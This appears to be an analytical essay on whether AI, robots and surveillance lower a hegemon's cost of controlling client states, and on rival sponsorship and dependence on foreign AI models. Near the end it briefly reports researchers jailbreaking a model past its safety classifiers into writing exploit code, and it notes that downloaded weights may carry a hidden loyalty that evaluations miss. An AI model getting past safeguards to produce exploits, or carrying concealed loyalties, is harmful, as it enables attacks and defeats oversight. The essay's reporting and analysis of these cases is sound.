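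Soldiers who fill these posts also need time at home between tours. If tours last six months, an army that deploys a third of its soldiers at a time can give each of them 12 months at home, so it needs 600,000 soldiers to fill 200,000 posts. To give them 24 months, it can deploy only a fifth at a time and needs a million. A machine that fills one post could therefore replace three to five soldiers, minus the people who repair and supervise it.

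The rule goes back to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). According to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), Quinlivan concluded from 13 historical cases that success required 20 troops per 1,000 people, and later used the ratio to argue that Iraq would need 500,000 foreign troops. The 1995 article is more cautious. Its ratios range from 2.2 in the American zone of occupied Germany to about 20 in Malaya and Northern Ireland, with 6.6 in the Dominican Republic in 1965. Quinlivan calls the cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and notes that not all of them ended in success.

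Later work has not settled on a number. The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, a study of seven past operations, says the standard figure rests on "some questionable assumptions". A US Army analysis described in The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) put the minimum at 2.8 per 1,000, rising with the level of violence. Another statistical analysis of past campaigns estimated a 50% chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 and a 75% chance with 40. A simple logistic curve through those two points gives about 55% at 20 per 1,000 and about a third with no troops, which suggests that troop numbers explain only part of the outcome. France had roughly 40 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants in Algeria in the late 1950s and largely defeated the guerrillas, but it still withdrew.

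For a country of 10 million, these estimates range from 28,000 to 400,000 troops. How hard the population resists probably affects the number needed more than any likely improvement in machinery. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that foreign forces relying on coercion need more troops per inhabitant than those trying to win local support. Automated enforcement is mainly a tool of coercion, so a hegemon that came to depend on it might need to fill more posts, even if it spent less on each.

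The ratios also count local forces. In Malaya in 1952, police and special constables made up about 71,000 of the 111,000 people in the security forces. A hegemon with a working client government may therefore have to supply only about a third of the total, or no one if the client's police can keep control on their own.

The cost of an occupation matters even if the hegemon never carries one out. A client government considering disobedience has to guess whether the hegemon would send 200,000 soldiers. If the hegemon could send machines instead, its threat would be more credible, and it might not have to send anything.

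### Why colonies stopped paying

Gartzke (2019) argues in *Blood and robots* that expensive labour helped to end colonial rule. Holding down a population takes many people, and the bombers and submarines that rich countries bought in place of soldiers cannot control a crowd. It became cheaper to let local dictators control the population. Ground robots could reverse this by taking over patrols and other routine tasks of occupation, so the earlier slides in *Democracy and Robots* warn of a possible "second colonial era".

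The historical claim comes from a theory by Gartzke and the economist Dominic Rohner. They argue that empires declined because labour became more expensive, the imperial powers' military advantage faded, and economic development reduced what a conqueror could gain by seizing land, minerals and factories. Robots would lower the cost of labour and might restore the military advantage for a while, but they would not make land more valuable.

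Two papers by Gartzke and Rohner bear on how much the gains from conquest matter. *To conquer or compel* finds that development makes states better able to project power but less willing to fight over tangible things such as territory. *Prosperous pacifists* examines whether territorial conquest declined because modern economies are hard to exploit by force or because rich states no longer want to conquer. The evidence supports the second explanation, as it links the decline to the development of the would-be attacker rather than its target.

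If rich states have lost interest in territory, cheap robots won't revive that interest. However, a rich state's soldiers are also expensive, so the same finding could mean that rich states still want territory but find it too expensive to take. The case for a new colonial era depends on the second explanation being at least partly true.

Portugal fits the labour theory fairly well. It was Western Europe's poorest colonial power, had cheap conscripts, and held its African colonies more than a decade longer than most of its neighbours held theirs. But it was also a dictatorship, so voters could not end the wars. The usual rival explanations for the end of empire are American pressure and the strength of nationalist movements, and neither depends on the cost of soldiers. Expensive labour was probably one cause among several, so cheap machines would remove only some of the reasons to leave.

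### The people behind Chinese surveillance

The Chinese government has watched the mostly Muslim Uyghur minority in Xinjiang, a region in western China, more closely than almost any other population. After deadly riots there in 2009, it recruited nearly 90,000 new police officers and increased the public security budget by 356%, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State*. Xinjiang had about 24 million people, so the new recruits alone came to nearly four per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with about 2.3 per 1,000 for the entire police force of the United States when Quinlivan wrote. This hiring is evidence against the idea that surveillance technology saves a great deal of labour, because the savings should have appeared first in Xinjiang.

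Most of these people did simple work close to residents' homes. According to a later Jamestown Foundation article, 95% of the advertised jobs were for assistant police linked to an estimated 7,500 "convenience police stations". Each station had six to thirty positions, and the advertisements implied about twelve assistants per station.

The surveillance needed fewer people than this hiring suggests. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, found that the assistant jobs paid well and required little education, which attracted many applicants from ethnic minorities. The jobs were partly a way to give Uyghurs a stake in the system that policed them, and a government that hires people for that reason will not dismiss them because a camera can do the work. Still, while the government was spending heavily on both technology and staff, the technology did not allow it to manage with fewer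 people.

By contrast, the political scientist Minxin Pei estimates in The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China as a whole has about 2 million uniformed police and about 100,000 agents in its domestic security agency. At the Stasi's ratio of officers to population, it would have 8.4 million secret police. But China also has up to 16 million informers, according to WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024), a radio programme with Pei as its guest.

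| | East Germany, 1989 | China, early 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time secret police, share of population | 0.6% | 0.007% |
| Informers, share of population | about 1.1% | up to 1.1% |

By these figures, China has about one eightieth as many secret police per head as East Germany had, but possibly as many informers. The figures somewhat understate China's political policing, because its ordinary police do much of the political surveillance. Even so, technology and a well-organized ruling party seem to have replaced paid officers much more than informers.

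Pei's explanation is that people can easily hide from machines. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, Pei notes that people can switch off their phones, lower their voices or wear masks, as some did during the November 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, and that only other people can gather the information machines then miss. Pei told the China Media Project that human intelligence and technology work best together. During the pandemic, the government tracked people through their phones but also relied on "grid management", in which local workers each look after a small area.

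Pei told the China Leadership Monitor that other countries could import the Chinese system's technology but not its labour and organization, because they cannot import the Communist Party. Most of the informers are volunteers, and the party can recruit them because it has leverage over ordinary people's lives. A foreign power's client government, if it relied on a small elite, would struggle to find one informer for every ninety inhabitants.

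### The crews behind the drones

Military drones have also needed many people to run them. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, compared with fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter mission. The comparison is rough because the Predator stayed up much longer. Many of the 168 were analysts who watched the video or mechanics who maintained the aircraft.

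The drones had moved people away from danger but had not replaced them. This reduces the hegemon's casualties much more than its wage bill.

Ukraine's robot assaults depend on people too. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes one near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, in which soldiers piloted the ground robots and drones remotely. Severini expects machines to take over more of the fighting while people move into maintenance, training and refinement of the systems.

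Remote crews also cost less to house and protect than a garrison, and they don't have to live among a hostile population. But a robot that patrols an occupied town has to work every day for years, in the rain and among children who throw stones, whereas one that takes a trench only needs to work for a day.

### What cheaper AI changes

Most of the evidence on staffing predates the AI systems of 2026, which can read messages in many languages, watch video and write reports. The price of a given level of AI performance has also been falling roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, the $100,000 review of 101,000 suspects' files would cost about $10,000 next year and $1,000 the year after, though the wages of the police who have to arrest the suspects would stay the same.

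The old figures are therefore out of date for work that is mainly reviewing information. An air force would need fewer analysts for each drone, and a secret police could read everything it intercepts. Some of the gaps Pei identified have also narrowed. Software can sometimes recognize a masked person by their walk, and a phone that goes offline just before every protest is a clue. But a whispered conversation in a kitchen is still private unless the room has a microphone or one of the speakers is an informer.

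The saving is limited because the hegemon still has to pay for the work that AI doesn't do. In the example with a cost of 5, administration and surveillance cost 1. If they became free, the total would fall to 4, the point at which the hegemon gains nothing by keeping control. A larger saving would require machines to replace people on the street, such as riot police, and there is still little prospect of that.

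Military equipment is getting cheaper, at least for air combat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the Valkyrie, an American combat drone, costs $2–5 million, and that the Pentagon wants drones that can replace crewed aircraft at a tenth to a hundredth of the price. Such drones would lower the cost of bombing a disobedient client state but would not help much with governing it.

The hegemon may not keep all the savings either, because a few companies supply much of the technology. Severini recounts that SpaceX and the Pentagon argued during the recent war with Iran over which subscription the military needed to control its drones, and that the cost of each drone doubled. Project Maven, an American military programme that uses AI to analyse drone video and other intelligence, grew from a $70 million contract into a $1.5 billion programme. Some of the extra money paid for new abilities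 rather than higher prices, but the increase suggests that armies spend part of their savings from AI on more AI.

### When the weaker side finds other targets

Gartzke thinks that war would still have costs if it were automated. People fight partly to show how much they are willing to suffer for what they want. A hegemon that risks only machines does little to show this, since it might not care enough to risk anything else. Its opponents may keep fighting in the hope that it will give up once people start to die. Gartzke therefore expects automated conflicts to be more frequent but less decisive.

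Opponents also need to be able to inflict casualties on the hegemon. If the hegemon replaces its soldiers on the battlefield with robots, destroying the robots achieves little because the hegemon can build more. Gartzke predicts that the weaker side will instead attack the hegemon's leaders, supply lines, allies and civilians. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect a shift towards terrorism and assassination. As an example of how casualties can lead to a withdrawal, Gartzke cites Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of 18 Americans in Mogadishu persuaded President Clinton to pull out.

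Retaliation could cancel much of the saving. In the last column of the cost table, machines do most of the patrols and the total is 2.2. If attacks on the hegemon's civilians brought the cost of casualties back to 0.5 and raised domestic opposition to 1.5, and a harsher occupation raised the cost of sanctions to 1.0 and of economic damage to 0.8, the total would be 4.5, and the hegemon would do better to give up control.

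Cheap drones make such retaliation easier. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 small drones hidden in lorries that its agents had sent deep into the country. The drones were worth a tiny fraction of the aircraft they destroyed. In the Red Sea from late 2023, American warships fired missiles costing around $2 million each at drones that Yemen's Houthi movement had launched, some of which cost a few thousand dollars. Both attackers had advantages that most subordinate populations lack. Ukraine has a state and an arms industry, and the Houthis had their own territory and Iranian help.

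A population under close surveillance would find it harder to build and hide drones, but it would need far fewer of them to make a garrison or an airport expensive to protect. The price gap between attack drones and the defenses against them may also narrow, because the hegemon can buy interceptor drones like the ones Ukraine has used to bring down many attack drones for only a few thousand dollars per interceptor.

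Hamas's breach of Israel's barrier around Gaza is the clearest case of a weaker side defeating automated control with simple equipment. Israel finished the barrier, about 65 kilometres long, in December 2021 at a cost of more than $1 billion. It combined a steel fence and an underground wall with cameras, radar, motion sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the cameras, communications towers and guns, then cut or blasted through the fence in dozens of places. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

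The technology was only part of the failure. The army had also misjudged Hamas's plan, and it had left few soldiers near the border, partly because it trusted the barrier. Any system that saves labour carries this danger, because the soldiers it replaces are no longer there to take over when it fails.

A rare failure can cost more than many years of savings. Suppose an automated barrier saves 2 units a year in soldiers' pay but has a 5% chance each year of a failure that costs 50. The expected loss is 2.5 units a year, so on average the barrier costs more than it saves, even though it saves money in most years. After Hamas broke through the Gaza barrier in October 2023, Israel called up about 300,000 reservists, which is far more labour than the barrier could have saved.

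Gaza differed from an ordinary subordinate state because Israel had withdrawn its soldiers and settlers in 2005 and was trying to contain the territory from outside rather than govern it. Israel also responded to the attack by invading and reoccupying much of Gaza rather than giving up control, because the attack had convinced most Israelis that control mattered more to their security than they had thought.

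In the decision rule, retaliation raises C but can raise B even more. Retaliation drove the United States out of Somalia, a distant country where it had little at stake. A hegemon that sees a neighboring subordinate state as a threat is more likely to respond by tightening control.

### What is still worth holding

How much a foreign power gains from control depends on what there is to take. It can count the barrels that leave an oil field and punish anyone who steals one, but it can't easily tell whether a programmer is working badly out of resentment or because the problem is hard. The most skilled workers can also emigrate, and a research team may lose its value when its members scatter. Gartzke therefore treats knowledge work as an exception to the rule that robots make exploitation cheap, and argues that a government has to reward such workers because it can't force them.

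A modern economy as a whole is easier to exploit than this suggests. Germany took roughly a third of the national output of France, an advanced industrial country, during the occupation of 1940–44, mostly by making the French government pay for the occupation. Most French people kept working because they had to eat. But the occupation lasted only four years, and a country whose best engineers had left or stopped trying would probably have had less to take in the tenth year than in the first.

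AI may weaken the protection that knowledge workers give their country. If AI systems come to do most of the programming and research, a hegemon would no longer need the cooperation of local programmers. But it would also have little reason to seize their economy, since it could run the same systems at home. It might still want things that software cannot supply, such as minerals, energy and a strategic location.

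For this reason, Gartzke expects the targets of a new colonial era to be mainly strategic, but also suggests that some places may become cheap enough to govern that a state takes what it would once have traded for. If control of a poor country brings in 2 a year and ordinary relations with it bring in 1.5, a hegemon will hold it only if control costs less than 0.5 a year. A human garrison would probably cost more than that, but a few drones and a compliant client government might not. Such control would be easy to end, because a modest rise in its cost, perhaps from a single attack on the hegemon's embassy, would make it no longer worthwhile.

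A hegemon may also be able to keep only the part of a country it wants. In 1965 Britain separated the Chagos Islands from its colony of Mauritius, and it later removed all the inhabitants, between 1,500 and 2,000 people, so that the United States could build a military base on Diego Garcia. Mauritius, with roughly 800,000 people to govern and an economy that depended on sugar, became independent in 1968.

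## Whether a rival power could still sponsor an exit

Even if a hegemon can afford to hold a subordinate state indefinitely, the state may still be able to leave with another great power's help. A sponsor can deter the hegemon from invading, supply arms and money, buy exports that the hegemon refuses, recognize a new government, and replace technology the state loses by leaving.

The United States helped Yugoslavia stay outside the Soviet bloc even though it disliked Yugoslavia's communist government. In June 1948 Stalin expelled the Yugoslav communists from the Cominform, the Soviet-led organization of communist parties, and the Soviet bloc then cut off trade. The United States lent Yugoslavia money from 1949, sent food after a drought in 1950 and began supplying weapons in 1951. It never formally promised to defend Yugoslavia, but Stalin could not be sure that an invasion would go unopposed.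 Yugoslavia was also unusually well placed to leave, because its communists had largely won power by themselves and there was no Soviet garrison in the country.

### How much sponsors have mattered

The best statistical evidence concerns recognition. Coggins (2011), in *Friends in High Places*, compiled data on secessionist movements and great-power recognition between 1931 and 2000, and found that international politics had important effects on which movements became states. Coggins (2017), in *How Do States Respond to Secession?*, adds that about two-thirds of those who demanded independence between 1931 and 2002 eventually achieved it, usually without a decisive military victory. When the strongest states agree on whether to support a movement, their position decides the outcome, and local politics decide it only when those states disagree.

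Great powers mostly follow their own interests when deciding whether to recognize a new state. They favour one that would weaken an enemy, but hesitate if they have separatists at home or fear that other great powers will ostracize them. Recognition may matter less than the figures suggest, because in most of the successful cases the parent government had agreed to let the territory go.

Most subordinate states are already recognized, so they need a sponsor's recognition less than secessionists do. It matters when a government the hegemon backed has been overthrown and the hegemon insists that it is still the lawful one. The Soviet Union recognized communist China the day after its proclamation in 1949, while the United States treated the defeated government on Taiwan as China's until 1979.

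Sponsors have also armed rebels. Chenoweth notes that the United States and the Soviet Union supplied dozens of armed groups during the Cold War, and that this competition effectively ended after 1991. Armed campaigns have done badly since then, but their success rate had been falling since the 1970s, when superpower sponsorship was still common. Foreign powers have resumed arming rebels on a smaller scale, for example in Syria and Libya.

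Chenoweth doubts that foreign governments decide whether unarmed campaigns succeed. Success has historically depended much more on mass participation and defections. This is a good reason not to expect a sponsor to create a successful uprising, but it is less relevant to a government that already controls its own territory and wants to stop obeying a hegemon.

Sponsors seem to have mattered a good deal to such governments. Sylvan and Majeski's partial list of American clients includes six whose client status ended, all between 1949 and the mid-1980s, while the Soviet Union was a rival. In at least four of these cases (China, Cuba, Ethiopia and South Vietnam), Moscow armed the winning side or the government that emerged. But Eastern Europe left Soviet control in 1989 without needing a rival's protection, because Moscow had decided not to fight. A state needs a sponsor most when its hegemon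 is willing to use force or cut off something essential.

### An alternative that nobody uses

A rival can help a weaker state without replacing its patron. In February 2009 Kyrgyzstan's president announced in Moscow that he would close an American air base, just after Russia had promised his country about $2 billion in loans and aid. The United States then raised the rent it paid from $17.4 million to $60 million a year and kept using the base until 2014. Kyrgyzstan was not an American client, but a client can bargain in the same way.

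Suppose a relationship produces 10 units a year for a hegemon and a subordinate state to divide. The state would get 2 on its own, so the hegemon can keep almost 8. Now a rival offers terms that would leave the state with 6. Switching costs 1 and succeeds with probability q, and the state gets nothing if it fails. The offer is therefore worth

6q − 1.

| Chance that a switch succeeds | Value of the rival's offer to the state | Most the hegemon can keep |
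|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 70% | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 8.0 |

At 50%, the offer is worth no more than going alone, so the state loses its bargaining power even though the rival is as generous as before. A hegemon could cause this by using AI to discover secret talks early or by threatening to withdraw services the state relies on. The state would then get worse terms, but observers would see no failed exit.

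Surveillance of the client government would also expose bluffs. Kyrgyzstan might have got a smaller increase if Washington had known how little it would accept. If a client really intends to leave, the hegemon may find out and act before the client is ready.

### What a sponsor needs

Sponsorship works when a rival exists, wants to help, can reach the subordinate state and can protect it during the switch. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of meeting all four is 41%. An AI advantage that cut one of those 80% chances to 20% would lower the overall chance to 10%, so the hegemon doesn't have to be superior in everything.

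A rival power can sponsor an exit even if it is much weaker than the hegemon. The Soviet economy was probably never much more than half the size of the American one, yet the Soviet Union kept Cuba's government supplied for three decades. An American lead in AI would not by itself remove China's factories, markets or nuclear weapons. To rule China out as a sponsor, the lead would have to produce a decisive military advantage, such as the ability to destroy China's nuclear forces before it could use them, or an economic advantage so large that China had little worth offering.

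**The rival wants to help.** AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a great power that regards AI as a decisive military resource will guard its best systems even from friendly countries. If AI is valuable mainly for economic growth, a leading power gains more by sharing it with allies. The second-place power may have a stronger reason to share than the leader, because it can win customers by giving away AI that the leader charges for. But the leader could offer that power access to better models in return for leaving the leader's clients alone.

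**The rival can reach the state.** Drones and automated analysis of satellite images would make it easier to stop ships and lorries carrying arms, but software is much harder to stop. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Rebels can get it as easily as governments can. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly reported that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks had reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But the computers needed to run large models for a whole government are as easy to intercept as any other heavy cargo.

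**The rival can protect the state during the switch.** Hungary and Georgia both showed that they wanted to leave before a sponsor was ready to defend them. Hungary declared itself neutral on 1 November 1956, and Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later, before anyone had offered the country protection. In April 2008 NATO promised that Georgia would one day become a member but gave no date, and that August Russian troops advanced deep into the country.

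The longer a state takes to switch patrons, the more likely the hegemon is to intervene before it finishes. If the chance of intervention is 5% a month, a state that needs six months has a 74% chance of finishing without intervention, while one that needs two years has only a 29% chance. Dependence on AI could lengthen the switch, because a government might have to replace systems in its tax office, power grid and army before it could risk a quarrel with the hegemon. AI surveillance could also raise the monthly risk by giving the hegemon earlier warning.

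Of the four conditions, protection during the switch looks the most vulnerable to an AI advantage, because the hegemon only has to act before the rival can help and doesn't have to defeat the rival.

### One AI power or two

Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes AI as a field with two powers. The United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15%. China was already far behind by this measure, though it could still do a lot with the computing power it had. Segal warns that the gap between leaders and followers could widen further if advanced models can rapidly improve their successors.

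If one power dominated AI, other great powers could still sponsor a state's exit by buying its exports, lending it money and perhaps extending a nuclear guarantee. American dominance after the Cold War is a rough precedent. Ecuador refused to renew the lease on an American air base at Manta, and the Americans left in 2009, even though no other country came close to matching their military power. But the United States had little reason to fight over the base. A dominant AI power that cared more could punish a disobedient client, and the sponsor would have no comparable AI to offer the client as a replacement.

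A second AI power would make help available to a state that wanted to leave, but it would also give the hegemon more reason to keep control. Under the simple decision rule for the cost of control, a hegemon gives up control when ordinary relations would bring in more than control does after costs. If control brings in 5 a year after costs and ordinary relations would bring in 6, the hegemon lets the state go. But if the state would then join a rival and the hegemon would lose 2 as a result, letting go is worth only 4, and the hegemon keeps control. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 partly because it feared that the country would drift towards the West.

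A second power therefore makes exit easier for a state that would otherwise face a determined hegemon alone, but harder for one whose hegemon would have lost interest and let it go.

The two powers could also respect each other's spheres of influence. A state inside one of these spheres would then be in almost the same position as in a world with a single AI power. Coggins's finding about agreement among strong states supports this, as does Krasner's observation that great powers have imposed their will most successfully where no rival objected.

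Smaller countries could try to provide a third choice. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve meaningful freedom to choose. Such a group could sell AI services to a departing state and buy its exports. Deterrence would be harder, because the members would have to agree to take risks for a country that might matter little to most of them.

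### Speed and the frontier premium

The capability gap between the two AI powers matters as much as their number. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., Carnegie Endowment, October 2026) sorts possible futures by how fast the best AI improves and by the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. It calls the combination of fast progress and a large gap "Chokepoint World". The other three scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

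The article is about how middle powers should prepare, but its two variables also affect what a sponsor can offer:

| Progress at the frontier | Frontier premium | What it would mean for rival sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | A trailing rival's models fall further behind, so leaving the leading power's orbit costs more every year |
| Slow | Large | The loss is serious but predictable, so a rival can compensate for it with money, arms or trade |
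| Fast | Small | A rival can match what the state loses, but has to keep supplying new models |
| Slow | Small | The state can download a good model once and use it for years |

In Chokepoint World, Winter-Levy and colleagues expect the gap between American and Chinese systems to grow rapidly. The United States would have the ability and the incentive to restrict access to its best models, as it briefly did in June 2026. A state leaving China's orbit would be in a much better position than one leaving America's, because its American sponsor would have the better technology. A lead in frontier AI therefore closes this route only for the leader's own clients, and may make it easier for other powers' clients to leave.

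With slow progress and a large gap, a state could calculate what it would lose. A mining country might accept worse AI in return for a guaranteed buyer for its copper. With fast progress and a small gap, a rival could make a state a very good offer today, but the state would have to trust the rival to keep supplying it. With slow progress and a small gap, access to models would hardly affect the decision, and the outcome would depend on money, arms and protection, as it did during the Cold War.

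Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the two variables are linked, and some arithmetic shows one reason why. The same delay in months is a larger gap when progress is faster. Suppose a rival's models are seven months behind and the usefulness of the best AI doubles at a steady rate:

| Time for the best AI to double in usefulness | Gap with a seven-month delay | Gap after two more years without a new model |
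|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 times | 6 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 36 times |
| 3 months | 5 times | about 1,300 times |

No single number measures how useful AI is, and the largest figure should not be taken literally. A tax office also doesn't need AI that is 1,300 times better, since its old model still reads tax returns as well as it ever did. The gap matters more to an army facing the hegemon's newest weapons or a bank facing its newest hacking tools.

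### Chinese models as an alternative supply

The obvious alternative to American AI today is the open-weight models that Chinese companies release for anyone to download. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, a figure Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress. An American congressional commission, quoted in the Pakistani newspaper The News, says China's open ecosystem lets it innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power.

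The delay is shorter for some abilities. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A state that fears its hegemon may value that hacking ability more than a better chatbot.

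Average users might not notice a gap of a few months. Martindale (2026) reports in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models deliver 90% of the capability of flagship models at a sixth of the cost, which suggests that flagship models add little for routine work. The remaining 10% could still matter a great deal if it includes the hardest problems in weapons design or cyber defence.

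American companies already use Chinese models heavily. The House committees examined three of these companies, including Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer.

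Poorer countries have similar reasons to use these models. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) argues that African developers choose models for practical reasons of affordability, access and agency. None of this yet shows that open-weight models can support an exit, because a company that changes its supplier does not usually risk an invasion, and a developer's needs differ from those of an air-defence network.

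The supply of Chinese models may also become less open. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Chinese developers have been making heavy losses with support from state funds, so they have a reason to start charging. The committee reads this as a deliberate plan to create dependence and then exploit it. The Republican chairs who signed the report want Congress to fund an American alternative, which gives them a reason to present the plan as more coherent than it may be. Even so, a subordinate state should not assume that the best Chinese model of 2028 will be free to download.

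The hegemon can also restrict the supply from its side. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the report's main recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure. These limits would apply inside the United States, but Washington could press its clients to adopt them too, as it pressed Britain to exclude the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. In 2020, after years of this pressure and new American sanctions on Huawei's chips, Britain ordered Huawei's equipment removed from those networks by 2027.

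The report also calls for an American open-weight initiative. If the initiative produced good models, American clients would have less need of Chinese ones. But they could also download the American models and keep using them after a quarrel with Washington, so competing with Beijing this way would reduce Washington's ability to cut clients off.

### What is left after the break

A downloaded model is a file, so a government can copy it, run it with free software on its own computers and adapt it to local languages without contacting the developer. The file still works if the developer later revokes the licence. Every request to a hosted model, however, goes to a computer that the supplier or the supplier's government can disconnect.

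DoorDash told investigators that one of its Chinese models would take six months to replace. This gives China little leverage, because the copy on DoorDash's servers would keep running even if Beijing banned the company from using it. The six months would matter only if Washington ordered DoorDash to stop. Similarly, if a state had downloaded its models from a rival, the rival would have less power over it than the difficulty of replacing the models suggests.

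The computers are a weaker point. Many governments rent them from American cloud companies, so a state could have Chinese model weights but nothing to run them on after a break with Washington. A state with its own data centre would be safer for a while. If 5% of its chips failed each year and it could not replace any, it would still have 77% of them after five years. But it could not add computing capacity, and its old chips might be too slow for the newer models its sponsor released.

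Updates and support also depend on the supplier. A state can repair some flaws in a frozen model and train it on new information, but it may lack the engineers to do this well. New hacking techniques will keep appearing, and attackers can study an open-weight model on their own machines for as long as they like. A sponsor would therefore have to supply chips, spare parts and engineers as well as weights. China's shortage of computing power might limit how many states it could equip.

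A cautious state could prepare by storing several models, buying spare hardware and training local staff while relations with the hegemon were still good. The hegemon might notice the hardware purchases, but downloading a public model is so common that it would be weak evidence of an intention to leave.

### One dependence for another

A state that escapes a hegemon with a rival's help may become subordinate to the rival. Chatham House, the British think tank, says that countries aligned with an AI superpower gain access to advanced technology without paying the full cost of developing it. But they have few options if the superpower's priorities change, and they may have to adopt its standards and values. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the spread of Chinese AI gives Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

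Cuba shows how harmful dependence on a new sponsor can be. Its economy shrank by about a third in the early 1990s after Soviet support ended, but the country did not return to American control.

Albania changed sponsors twice. Until 1948 it was nearly a Yugoslav satellite, and it used Stalin's quarrel with Yugoslavia to break away. When it fell out with Moscow in 1960–61, China replaced much of the Soviet aid. China stopped its aid in 1978, and Albania continued without a sponsor. Each sponsor was farther away than the last, and after 1948 none could easily send an army. Albania's government gained a great deal of independence, though its people stayed poor and lived under one of the harshest dictatorships in Europe.

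In both cases the new patron was distant and had trouble using force if the state disobeyed. AI could weaken this protection, because a patron can disable a hosted service from any distance. Downloaded model weights restore some of it, because the state keeps them if the relationship ends.

Unlike rifles, the weights may also contain a hidden loyalty to the sponsor, which would remain after a political break. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect how Chinese models differ in behaviour and security. A state could reduce this risk by using models from both powers to check each other's work, but this would fail if both models missed the same flaw.

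After a state switches patrons, its former hegemon can become the alternative to the new one. In the bargaining example, a new patron that tried to keep 8 of the 10 units would risk losing the state to its former patron. This works only if the former hegemon would take the state back on decent terms and the state could survive a second switch. Forethought recommends that middle powers adopt frontier AI widely, because AI companies then lose more by cutting them off. But a state that builds everything around one supplier's models will be slower to switch again, and so gives up some of the bargaining power it gained by leaving.

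## How dependence on foreign AI models could hold a state in place

A hegemon that supplies a state's AI can punish disobedience without military force. It can suspend an account, withhold a new model or stop fixing an old one, and the client government then has to explain to the public why services such as tax collection have stopped working. The closest thing to a test came in June 2026, when an American order led to two of the most capable models being withdrawn from users worldwide.

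### The shutdown of June 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the company thought the model's ability to find security flaws in software made it too risky to distribute more widely. The organizations used it to find and fix flaws in their own code, in a programme called Project Glasswing. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended the programme to about 150 more organizations, including suppliers of power, water and health care, in more than 15 countries.

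On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company an order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

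The government's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reported in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal bases for the order: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about exports that might be diverted to military intelligence.

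The letter followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do the same. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control agency, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

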